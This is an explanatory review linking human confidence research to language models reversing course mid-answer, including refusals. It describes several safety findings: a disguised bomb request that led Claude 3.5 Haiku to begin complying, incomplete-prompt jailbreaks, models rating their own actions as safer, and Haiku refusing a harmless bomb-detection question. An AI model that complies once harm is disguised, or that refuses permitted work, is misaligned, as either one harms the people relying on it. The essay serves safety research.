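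In *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the accounts by fitting models to behaviour and checking them against brain activity. Fourteen people completed 2,160 trials each. They chose left or right within 1.5 seconds, then gave a rating from "certain left" to "certain right" while the dots kept moving. The rating deadline was 0.7 seconds in some blocks and 3 seconds in others. Even with the longer deadline, people took only 0.38 seconds on average, so they left most of the available evidence unused. With the shorter deadline, they changed their minds less and their final answers were less accurate.

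Models in which people stop when the evidence reaches a confidence bound fitted the data better than models with an internal time limit. The behavioural fits slightly favoured two processes over one, but were inconclusive.

The researchers then examined the centro-parietal positivity, a brain wave recorded at the scalp that tends to rise as evidence accumulates. About half a second before the first response, it was already higher on trials that people later rated with more certainty. In the single-process model, the evidence required for the first choice falls as the deadline approaches, so early choices rest on more evidence than late ones, and confidence starts from the evidence accumulated by the time of the choice. In the two-process model, confidence starts from the same point on every trial. Only the single-process model reproduced the difference before the first response, although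 neither predicted the larger wave seen under time pressure.

In the public reviews of *A single evidence accumulation process*, one reviewer objects that this shows only that confidence draws on the state of the first process. A separate process that combined that state with further information could produce the same early difference. Grogan and colleagues tested one model of roughly this kind, and it matched the brain wave poorly, but many other such models are possible. They also compared the models with the brain wave mostly by eye. For now, the evidence that confidence draws on the same information as the choice is much stronger than the evidence that a single process computes both.

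### When confidence changes the weight of new evidence

When van den Berg and colleagues fitted their model, they let the thresholds vary but assumed that evidence counts equally before and after the choice. If a participant had discounted late evidence against the first choice, the fit could have shown a stricter threshold instead. The difference matters because someone with a strict threshold will still change their mind given enough contrary evidence, unlike someone who ignores it.

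In log-odds, an unbiased person who sees new evidence simply adds it to the old:

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × (log-odds from the new evidence), with w = 1

Suppose someone is 80% sure of a choice, which is a log-odds of 1.39, and then sees contrary evidence worth −2.5. The total is −1.11, so the first choice has a 25% chance of being right and the person should switch. If the person instead gives contrary evidence a weight of w = 0.3, the total is 0.64, and they remain 65% sure. If w = 0, their confidence stays at 80% no matter how much contrary evidence they see.

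In a drift-diffusion model of the second decision, earlier confidence can act in two ways. It can shift the starting point toward the first choice, which may be reasonable, since the person had grounds for that choice and each new piece of evidence still counts in full. It can also produce confirmation bias by biasing the drift, so that evidence for the first choice moves the balance faster than evidence against it. The two affect response times differently, because the shift in starting point has a fixed size and matters most when the second decision is quick, while the effect of a biased drift grows as evidence comes in.

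*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies, with 28, 23 and 25 people. Participants watched moving dots for about a third of a second, chose a direction and rated their confidence. They then saw a second set of dots and chose again. The second set always had the same true direction as the first, so it was always helpful, and participants knew they could use it.

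People are usually right more often when they are confident, so comparing confident and unconfident trials would mix the effects of confidence and accuracy. To separate them, the researchers had some dots move in the wrong direction, 5% in one condition and 15% in the other, and adjusted the number moving the right way to keep accuracy equal. More motion in both directions makes people feel surer without making them more accurate. In the first study, this raised confidence by 2.4 percentage points, while accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. The increase was small, and some participants showed the reverse, but those whose confidence rose more also showed a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). The same relationship appeared in the other two studies.

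In the second study, people could make their final choice as soon as they were ready. The researchers fitted ten drift-diffusion models to the results. In the best-fitting model, high confidence moved the starting point toward the first choice and biased the drift in its favour, and the effect on the drift was larger.

The third study used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Rollwage and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each person's left or right choice from brain activity during the first set of dots. They then applied it to brain activity during the second set and measured how quickly its output moved toward the true direction. After confident choices, the output moved faster than usual if the new dots supported the choice, and hardly at all if they contradicted it.

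One weakness of this design is that the second set of dots always showed the correct direction, so it contradicted the first choice only when that choice was wrong. Whatever made someone misread the first display, such as a lasting tendency to see leftward motion, could also have made them slow to read the second. Adjusting confidence while keeping accuracy equal gives some protection against this, but the drift estimates don't rely on that adjustment alone.

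Later work supports parts of this result. In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, people's own earlier choice and confidence biased the drift in both experiments but clearly affected the starting point in only one. Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, showed 34 people the same pair of circles twice and asked each time which was larger. People changed their answer on 12.0% of trials when their initial confidence was high and 20.5% when it was low. The researchers compared high and low confidence within each level of difficulty, and the effect remained after they accounted for whether the first answer was right. But these rates can't distinguish an effect on the starting point from a biased drift.

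People can also skew the evidence before they weigh it, by choosing what to look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants judged which of two patches held more dots, then had four seconds to look at the patches as they liked before choosing again. They tended to look for evidence that supported what they already believed.

None of these experiments involved language models, but they suggest that a confidence signal can help a model correct itself only if commitment does not distort how it processes later evidence. Suppose a linear probe estimates the probability that complying was right, and the model should stop when that estimate falls below some threshold. If starting to comply makes the model give too little weight to the harm in what it has written, the estimate may stay high while the answer gets worse. Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy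 because it would also stop harmless answers that the model is only slightly unsure about.

A language model writes the text it later uses as evidence, so it is more like the people who chose which patch to look at than like those in the experiments by Rollwage and colleagues. Whether commitment biases a model at all is a separate question. Researchers can test this by showing the model its own earlier answer.

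## Language models shown their own earlier answer

People usually remember their choices, so an experimenter can't easily find out how the same person would judge the same question without having committed to an answer. A language model carries only the text from one turn to the next, so an experimenter can remove its commitment by deleting its answer from the text. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in their experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They based its overall design on human studies of changes of mind, including the one by Resulaj and colleagues.

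### The two-turn task

In the first turn, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, it saw the question again with advice from another language model and gave a final answer. Its first answer either stayed visible or was blanked out as "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, contradicted it, or was also blanked out (neutral advice). The researchers also told the model how accurate the adviser was, from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%. They had invented the adviser, so they could set both its answers and its accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

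The researchers did not ask the model how confident it was. They took its scores for the tokens "a" and "b" at the point where it had to name its choice, and converted them into a probability:

confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) / (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

Here x_a and x_b are the scores, and τ corrects for the model's overconfidence. If a leads b by 5, an uncorrected conversion (τ = 1) gives 99% confidence in a. The researchers chose τ using 40,000 separate questions, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. The best value was 3.3, which lowers the confidence for the same lead to 82%. Even with this correction, confidence and accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points on average.

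### A visible answer is harder to drop

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of trials with the first answer hidden, and in 13.1% with it shown. Most of those reversals followed contrary advice:

| Advice | Reversals, first answer hidden | Reversals, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Contradicts | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

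(The 12% follows from the other figures, since the average weights the three kinds of advice equally.)

The neutral trials are the cleanest comparison because the model learned nothing new in them. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, its confidence in that answer stayed, on average, almost exactly where it should have been. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high, and it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

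When the earlier answer is hidden, a "reversal" is a second attempt at the question that comes out differently through chance or a small change in wording. It is not really a change of mind, because the text contains no earlier answer to overturn. The gap between 32.5% and 13.1% therefore measures how strongly seeing the earlier answer leads the model to repeat it. When Gemma could see its earlier answer and something contradicted that answer, it changed the answer 39.2% of the time.

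To check whether Gemma was simply copying the letter it was shown, the researchers asked it the trivial question of which of two numbers was even, and on some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. The bias also didn't depend on recalling facts from training. When the questions were about invented cities and the prompt listed all their latitudes, Gemma still reversed its answer less often when the answer was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

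The effect of showing the first answer depended on whose answer it was said to be. When the researchers attributed it to a different language model, the reversal rate was 33.2% with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. This is evidence against plain anchoring, in which any visible answer would pull the final one toward it.

### Contrary advice counts for too much

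Gemma also gave up its answers too easily under disagreement, which looks at first like the opposite fault. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. If p is the confidence in the first answer and q is the accuracy of an adviser who contradicts it, then

new confidence = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The new confidence should be

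0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

That is a drop of 17 points, and the first answer is still more likely to be correct. With its answer hidden, Gemma moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer. Here that would mean a drop of 43 points, which would leave Gemma 37% confident in its first answer, and it would switch.

With the answer shown, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. In the example, confidence would fall by 34 points and rise by 21, ending at 67%, close to the ideal 63%. This calculation applies average effects to a single case, but the same partial cancellation appears in the data. After contrary advice, Gemma was 30 points underconfident with its answer hidden and only 9 points overconfident with it shown. A model can therefore have roughly sensible confidence because two errors offset each other, and a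 change in either error would upset that balance.

The formula also implies a simple rule for switching. The new confidence falls below one half exactly when p is less than q, so the model should change its answer only if the adviser is more reliable than its own judgement. With its answer hidden, Gemma's switching points were far higher:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | An ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
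|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the top row guesses, so its advice carries no information, yet its disagreement was usually enough to overturn an answer the model held with 70% confidence. People in the 2009 experiment made the opposite error and kept their first answer until the evidence clearly favored the other one.

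The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is doubtful if the adviser was supposedly trained on the same data. But if the two shared mistakes, a disagreement would be even stronger evidence for the more accurate one's answer, so shared mistakes wouldn't justify deferring to an adviser that is only guessing.

Agreement produced about 1.1 times the ideal update, so Gemma showed no sign of the human confirmation bias that Rollwage and colleagues measured, at least with its answer hidden. With the answer shown, its confidence was usually above 90% already, which left little room to detect such a bias. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to defer, though deference alone would not explain why agreement had so little extra effect. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it told the model that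 it could change its answer, which can read as a hint to do so right after a disagreement.

### Which models and questions gave the same result

| Model | Fall in reversals when the answer is shown | Rise in confidence when shown | Response to contrary advice, relative to the ideal (answer hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 21 points | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 20 points | 3.40 times |
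| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 14 points | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not measurable | not measurable |

OpenAI does not release the token scores of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the researchers could track only its answers, on 150 questions per condition. Its bias toward its earlier answer may also be partly reasonable. That answer carries some real information because it sums up reasoning the model would otherwise have to repeat.

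The two errors did not cancel in GPT-4o. After contrary advice, it reversed 83.8% of its answers when they were visible, barely fewer than the 87.9% when they were hidden, and it ended up 25 points underconfident. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers did not study it further.

The bias also appeared in a set of four-option trivia questions, and a statistical model fitted to Gemma's trivia answers predicted its behaviour on school mathematics problems fairly well. All these figures come from the preprint, and a journal version has since appeared.

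Later work suggests that telling a model it wrote something has a much weaker effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 model versions rate identical answers attributed either to themselves or to another assistant. Models rated answers about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answers were labeled as their own. In a related test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors were evidently easy to catch, so the test could not show whether the label affects models' willingness to correct harder ones.

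### Whether models use their confidence

In the two-turn task, low confidence predicted reversals, but it may not have caused them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish prediction from causation by letting models decline to answer.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option trivia questions with no way to abstain, and researchers measured its confidence on each one. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option, and GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. The earlier confidence readings predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer, and ten more points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. It is impossible to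 judge whether 77% is a sensible threshold, because the prompt urged caution but set no payoffs, whereas the safe and risky targets that van den Berg and colleagues used had set payoffs.

For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could alter. They averaged its hidden states over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions on which the preference was weak. Adding the difference to the hidden state should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should do the reverse. On 500 other questions, the unaltered model abstained 28% of the time. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between those extremes.

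A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split deserves some scepticism because the analysis measured the shift in confidence partly by the score of the abstention option. Gemma always gave its top-scoring option, so it abstained exactly when abstention scored highest. Attributing changes in abstention to this measure is therefore close to saying that the output changed because the output scores did. The vector has a similar problem, since the researchers built it from the contrast between answering and abstaining. The steering shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it could equally be a readiness to answer or an estimate of being right.

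In the last test, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. Models abstained more when the level was higher, and the original confidence readings still predicted which questions a model would skip. But the models followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even at a stated level of about 46%. Gemma barely followed the instruction until the researchers generated 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best.

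*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separates readiness from correctness more cleanly and includes newer models such as Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 preview. Each model answered a question and, when asked, rated its own confidence. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the models that answered without reasoning first, confidence from token scores usually predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden state just after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining, reflected the later choice more than the answer's correctness.

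This suggests that if a safety system stops a model partway and asks whether its answer is acceptable, the reply might similarly reflect the model's readiness to continue more than the harm in the text. The answer's token scores would be a better source for factual questions, but harm has no equivalent pair of "a" and "b" tokens.

### From facts to harm

The two-turn task differs in three important ways from a case where a model is partway through a harmful answer. Its questions have a right answer, whereas the line between acceptable and harmful is partly a matter of policy. The model also gets a new turn and an explicit invitation to reconsider, which it doesn't get in the middle of an ordinary answer. Finally, the contrary advice comes from outside, so Gemma's overreaction to it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has only its own text to go on.

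The biggest difference is what the earlier answer contains. The letter "b" shows a commitment but contains no evidence about latitude, so hiding it removes only the commitment. Hiding three paragraphs of a harmful answer would remove both a commitment and evidence of harm, so the comparison used for latitudes would no longer isolate the bias.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest existing test, which keeps the content fixed and changes only where it appears. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. They tended to judge an action as safer when it was in their own earlier output than when a user's message presented it. The effect was usually strongest for actions the model had really produced, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Stating in the user's message that the model was the author had little effect,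 which fits the small effect of labels that Satla and Nagaraj found. This result seems to conflict with the two-turn task, where a label naming another author removed the bias. Perhaps a label can override a conversation layout that implies the model wrote something, but can't by itself make the model treat text as its own.

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, though, and a model that rates its text as risky might still go on writing it. An equivalent of the two-turn experiment would have to measure whether the model stops. It could run as follows:

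1. Collect requests that human judges have labelled as ones to answer or ones to decline, including harmless requests that look alarming. Have the model choose between complying and declining, and calibrate its confidence against the labels.
2. Pair each request with partial answers at several levels of harm, from none to severe. Use some that the model wrote itself and some that testers wrote.
3. Present each partial answer either as the model's own unfinished reply or as another author's draft that the model must continue or abandon. The words stay identical, so only the ownership changes.
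4. Record how often the model breaks off, for harmful and harmless requests alike. Otherwise, a model that abandons everything would look ideal.

Using several levels of harm would help separate two effects of commitment that Rollwage and colleagues distinguished in people, a shifted starting point and a reduced weight on evidence. Suppose a severe passage, compared with a harmless one, lowers the log-odds of continuing by 2.5 in another author's draft but by only 1.0 in the model's own reply. Ownership would then have reduced the weight of the evidence to w = 0.4. If the drop were 2.5 in both cases but the model's own replies started from higher log-odds, commitment would have shifted only the starting point.

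## Models that begin to comply and then refuse

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a mid-answer reversal through the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The user asked how to make a bomb but disguised the word "bomb", so Haiku had to work it out. Haiku wrote the word, restated the request and gave a sentence of real information, then began a new sentence with "However" and declined to go further. When someone makes the same request openly, Haiku refuses from its first word.

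To see what changed, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates much of Haiku's internal computation with 30 million components called features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a type of weapon or the end of a sentence. The researchers can draw a graph of the features that led to any token Haiku writes. The imitation is imperfect, so each graph is only a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or amplifying the same features in Haiku itself. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

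### Recognising the request late

When a user openly asks how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate more general features for harmful requests, which make Haiku more likely to begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

Haiku processed the disguised request differently. Several groups of features each contributed part of the hidden word to the output, and nothing in the graph represented the whole word before Haiku wrote it. Haiku also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which is consistent with it never having combined the parts internally.

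Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Haiku's text by then contained the word "bomb" and, separately, a request for instructions about something unnamed. The researchers found two plausible harm or refusal features active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of their levels for the open request. Haiku produced the next few words mostly by copying and following grammar. The features for making a bomb became active only when Haiku's own sentence joined "make" to "bomb", reaching roughly 80% of their level for the open request.

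To test this account, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features early, on the word "bomb". The harmful-request features then became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect, raising the chance of refusal from negligible to 6% at most. The researchers activated the specific feature at ten times the strength it later reached naturally, so the test shows that this feature can trigger a refusal, but not that its absence was the only thing preventing one.

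### Commitment through grammar

Once Haiku had restated the request, its chance of refusing rose, collapsed and rose again:

| Point in the answer | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| After writing the disguised word | Negligible |
| After restating the request | About 5%, starting with the next word |
| One word later | About 30% |
| After naming the first ingredient | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
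| At the start of the next sentence | Haiku refuses in the published answer |

The 5% is the chance that Haiku says "I" and goes on to refuse, while the 30% covers answers that finish the phrase vaguely and decline within the same sentence. The exact numbers are also sensitive to wording, because replacing one word of the prompt with a similar one made refusal likely at the point where it had been 5%. Still, if Haiku otherwise followed the published path, about a third of its answers (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) would have declined before naming any ingredient, which a single transcript can't show.

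The collapse is hard to explain by evidence accumulation alone, because each further ingredient made the text more clearly harmful, yet Haiku became less likely to stop. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to grammar and self-consistency, since once a list has begun, words that continue it are likely to come next. They checked the plausible alternatives at each position and found that Haiku would very probably keep listing until it reached a comma or full stop.

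One way to fit this into the accumulation account, though the researchers do not propose it, is to give grammar a term of its own:

log-odds of refusing now = evidence of harm so far + how well a refusal fits here

Suppose the evidence of harm is worth +4. In the middle of a list, where a refusal fits badly, the second term might be −9, for a total of −5 and a less than 1% chance of refusal. At the start of a sentence, the second term might be only −2, and the same evidence then gives an 88% chance. The evidence is equally strong at both points, but it can affect the output only where the sentence allows. A person's hand has no equivalent constraint, since it can change direction at any point along its path.

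Kim, Park and Choi found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) that, like Haiku, openly available models tended to refuse only after the harmful sentence had ended.

### What the new-sentence features do

In the graph for "However", harmful-request features combined with features that respond to full stops and other signs of a new sentence to promote a contrasting word. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and a direct refusal beginning with "I" more likely.

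Lindsey and colleagues then set the new-sentence features to zero in two ways. In the first, they froze attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, so Haiku drew on the same earlier tokens as before. Haiku mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. In the second, they let attention change in response, and Haiku went on complying.

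The second result indicates that new-sentence features help determine whether a refusal starts, by changing where attention goes. The graphs can't show how the features change attention, because the graphs treat the attention pattern as fixed. The first result alone would suggest that these features affect only the wording of a refusal.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues offer a first method for filling this gap. Attention consists of many units called heads. Each head gives every available token a score and draws most on those with the highest scores. Leaving aside some correction terms, a score is a sum over pairs of features:

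score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head links the two. In a multiple-choice question, this breakdown showed that some heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features. When the researchers moved those features to another option, Haiku's answer changed.

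A refusal might work similarly, with attention heads at the start of a sentence favouring earlier tokens that carry features for harm, but this is a guess. The method also explains only attention scores, not the final attention pattern, which depends on how each token's score compares with the others. A full explanation would also have to cover why the other tokens scored lower.

### An opening refusal that also holds

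Grammar can also keep a model refusing. In a follow-up case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the researchers disguised the word "bomb" in a new way, and Haiku refused at once. They then changed the request from making a bomb to detecting one, which is harmless. Haiku answered when the word was undisguised or in the earlier disguise. With the new disguise, it refused and said that it did not give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which nobody had requested.

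In the graph, the word "creating" was influenced by both the topic of bombs and the opening words "I do not provide", which need to be followed by something Haiku would refuse to provide. The researchers tested each influence by suppressing the matching features. Without the bomb features, Haiku instead said that it did not help identify or detect specific people or groups, which it also refuses to do. Without the refusal features, it named "bomb detection", the actual topic. That sentence was still a refusal because its opening words were already written.

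Haiku did not recover at the next sentence, where it advised the user to contact the police. So a new sentence may make a reversal possible without making it likely. The graph also did not show why Haiku began to refuse, because it traced the refusal to parts of Haiku's computation that the replacement model does not reproduce. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

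### Restarting after a push off topic

The Haiku cases are detailed but few. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied far more reversals in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models harmless questions about everyday tasks, such as how to organise a closet. As each model wrote, they changed its hidden state at every token to push the response toward an unrelated topic, a technique called activation steering.

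In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics. The researchers call this kind of recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance.

The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each topic so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A second language model scored the attempts and marked where each explicit restart began. In 4,877 trials, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of the time. About half of those restarts improved the answer, for a headline rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models all stayed below 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted. These rates exclude responses that drifted back to the question without an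 explicit restart.

Llama could have restarted because it detected the steering or because it processed its own off-topic words. To find out, the researchers took the openings of steered answers and had the unsteered model continue from them. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matched trials with the steering still on. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic words alone were therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering made restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer. Even without steering, the model did not explicitly correct most of the off-topic openings.

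The words explain less about what happened next. After a restart, the model had to stay on topic while the push continued. The researchers compared three conditions, this time scoring only the text that followed:

| What came before the steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own path to a restart | 54.5 |

An ordinary on-topic passage produced a little under half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be an especially strong cue to stay on topic, or from an internal process that the restart triggers.

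### Twenty-six features and the effect of training

McKenzie and colleagues looked for such a process by comparing the activity of Llama's features on answers paired with the right question and on the same answers paired with the wrong one. They selected 26 features whose activity differed. In trials that ended in a successful restart, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in trials where the model answered correctly from the start.

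Setting all 26 features to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower either rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but about three-quarters of restarts occurred without them. About half of them responded at least as strongly to on-topic text as to off-topic text, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing the features lowered the success rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three trials out of 240, which is too few to add much evidence.

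The researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that wander off topic, admit it and correct themselves. They excluded the off-topic parts from the training signal so that the model would not learn to wander. With more of these examples in its training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Prompting had a similar effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Telling it to stop and return to the question when it noticed a drift raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. The training result comes from a single recipe that did not include practice under steering, which might have taught the model to correct itself more effectively.

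McKenzie and colleagues did not push models toward harmful content, so their results may not apply to refusals. An off-topic answer conflicts with the user's question, which stays in the model's context throughout, but a harmful answer may be exactly what the user asked for.

### A model's own words as late evidence

A person watching moving dots can start to respond before their brain has processed everything they saw, and the late evidence can change their mind. A language model has already processed all its outside evidence when it starts to write, so if it reverses partway, something else must have changed.

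The best-supported explanation is that the model's own words trigger the refusal. They were enough to trigger restarts in Llama, and Haiku's restatement activated features that the disguised request had not. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports a related effect in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Fixing the text of the reasoning greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused. But a fixed text preserves both the evidence in the reasoning and any commitment it expresses, so this result can't separate their effects.

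Haiku's restatement added no facts to the request, but it could still count as evidence, possibly because of how a model processes text. Each token passes through the layers once, in order, so a result that emerges in a late layer may come too late for the earlier layers that could have used it. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found such failures in questions requiring two steps of recall. Once the model writes the result, the new word starts again at the first layer, and every layer can use it. In Haiku's case, the parts of the disguised word came together only in the output, so no layer could process the whole word until Haiku had written it.

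### Further computation

Every additional token also gives a model another pass through its layers, even if the token means nothing. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) by placing filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate results from the hidden states at the dots. When they copied the stored information at those positions from one question to another, the first question's answer rose on average from about 236th to 15th among the candidates. In these tasks, a model kept processing a question after reading it, and the results affected its answer.

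Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Many did better with filler tokens, but the gain depended on the filler and the task. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. Extra work on the question can't explain that gain, so filler must also help in other ways, perhaps by changing how attention is distributed.

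These experiments used arithmetic, recall and similar puzzles, not judgements of harm. A similar experiment on the Haiku case would insert neutral tokens after the disguised word and check whether the harmful-request features became active without a restatement. If they did, time to process the prompt would be enough to activate them. Otherwise, their activation would depend on the restatement itself.

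### Chance in sampling

Models may sometimes reverse course even when no new evidence appears late in the response. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each. The runs varied the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling departs from the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across runs. At the highest temperature, changing only the seed altered the verdict for 13–24% of requests. Some of this variation is noise from grading and hardware, since 5–12% of verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Verdicts varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where the line between harmful and acceptable is unclear.

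Larsen compared separate answers and did not look for reversals within one. But if small random differences can decide how an answer starts, they may also decide whether it turns. Suppose each new sentence carries the same chance p of switching to a refusal, whatever the text says. The chance of at least one switch in k sentences is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, 64% of 20-sentence answers would contain a late refusal, even though the evidence never changed. If a refusal tends to continue once begun, as in Haiku's answer about detecting a bomb, models would also switch from compliance to refusal more often than the reverse by chance alone.

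A late refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised something new. A better test is whether the model becomes more likely to refuse as the text becomes more harmful, measured at comparable points such as the starts of sentences. There is a little evidence of this kind from Haiku, whose chance of refusing rose from negligible to 5% after it restated the request. Sampling can't explain that rise, because it only picks among tokens whose probabilities the model has already set.

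### How this differs from evidence in transit

A person's choice doesn't affect how the dots move, but Haiku wrote the restatement that exposed the request only because it had begun to comply. A person's late evidence also runs out within a few hundred milliseconds, while a model's grows with every token it writes.

Haiku's reversal looks more like a kind the 2009 model could not explain, in which people remember something relevant only after committing. The prompt contained all the information Haiku needed, but Haiku did not connect the bomb with the request for instructions.

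The human delay between deciding and moving has a closer match in language models, because a model's preference can also form before its output shows it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write several lines about a sum before giving a yes-or-no answer. At each token, they compared the probabilities of the two answers. The model's preference settled on its eventual answer an average of 17–31 tokens before that answer appeared, even when the answer was wrong.

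A preference for refusing could likewise settle in the middle of a clause but not show until the next sentence. If so, the words in between would not have caused the reversal, even though they came just before it. This would be harder to measure than for a yes-or-no verdict, because a refusal can begin in many ways.

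## Training a model to turn back after a harmful start

Claude 3.5 Haiku turned back partway through an answer, but many safety-trained models rarely do. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, a problem they call shallow safety alignment.

Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same instructions. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed just by making a few opening words more likely.

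To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two models token by token. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each instruction. At each position in those answers, they measured how far the models' predictions for the next token differed:

D = Σ p_safe(v) × ln(p_safe(v) / p_base(v))

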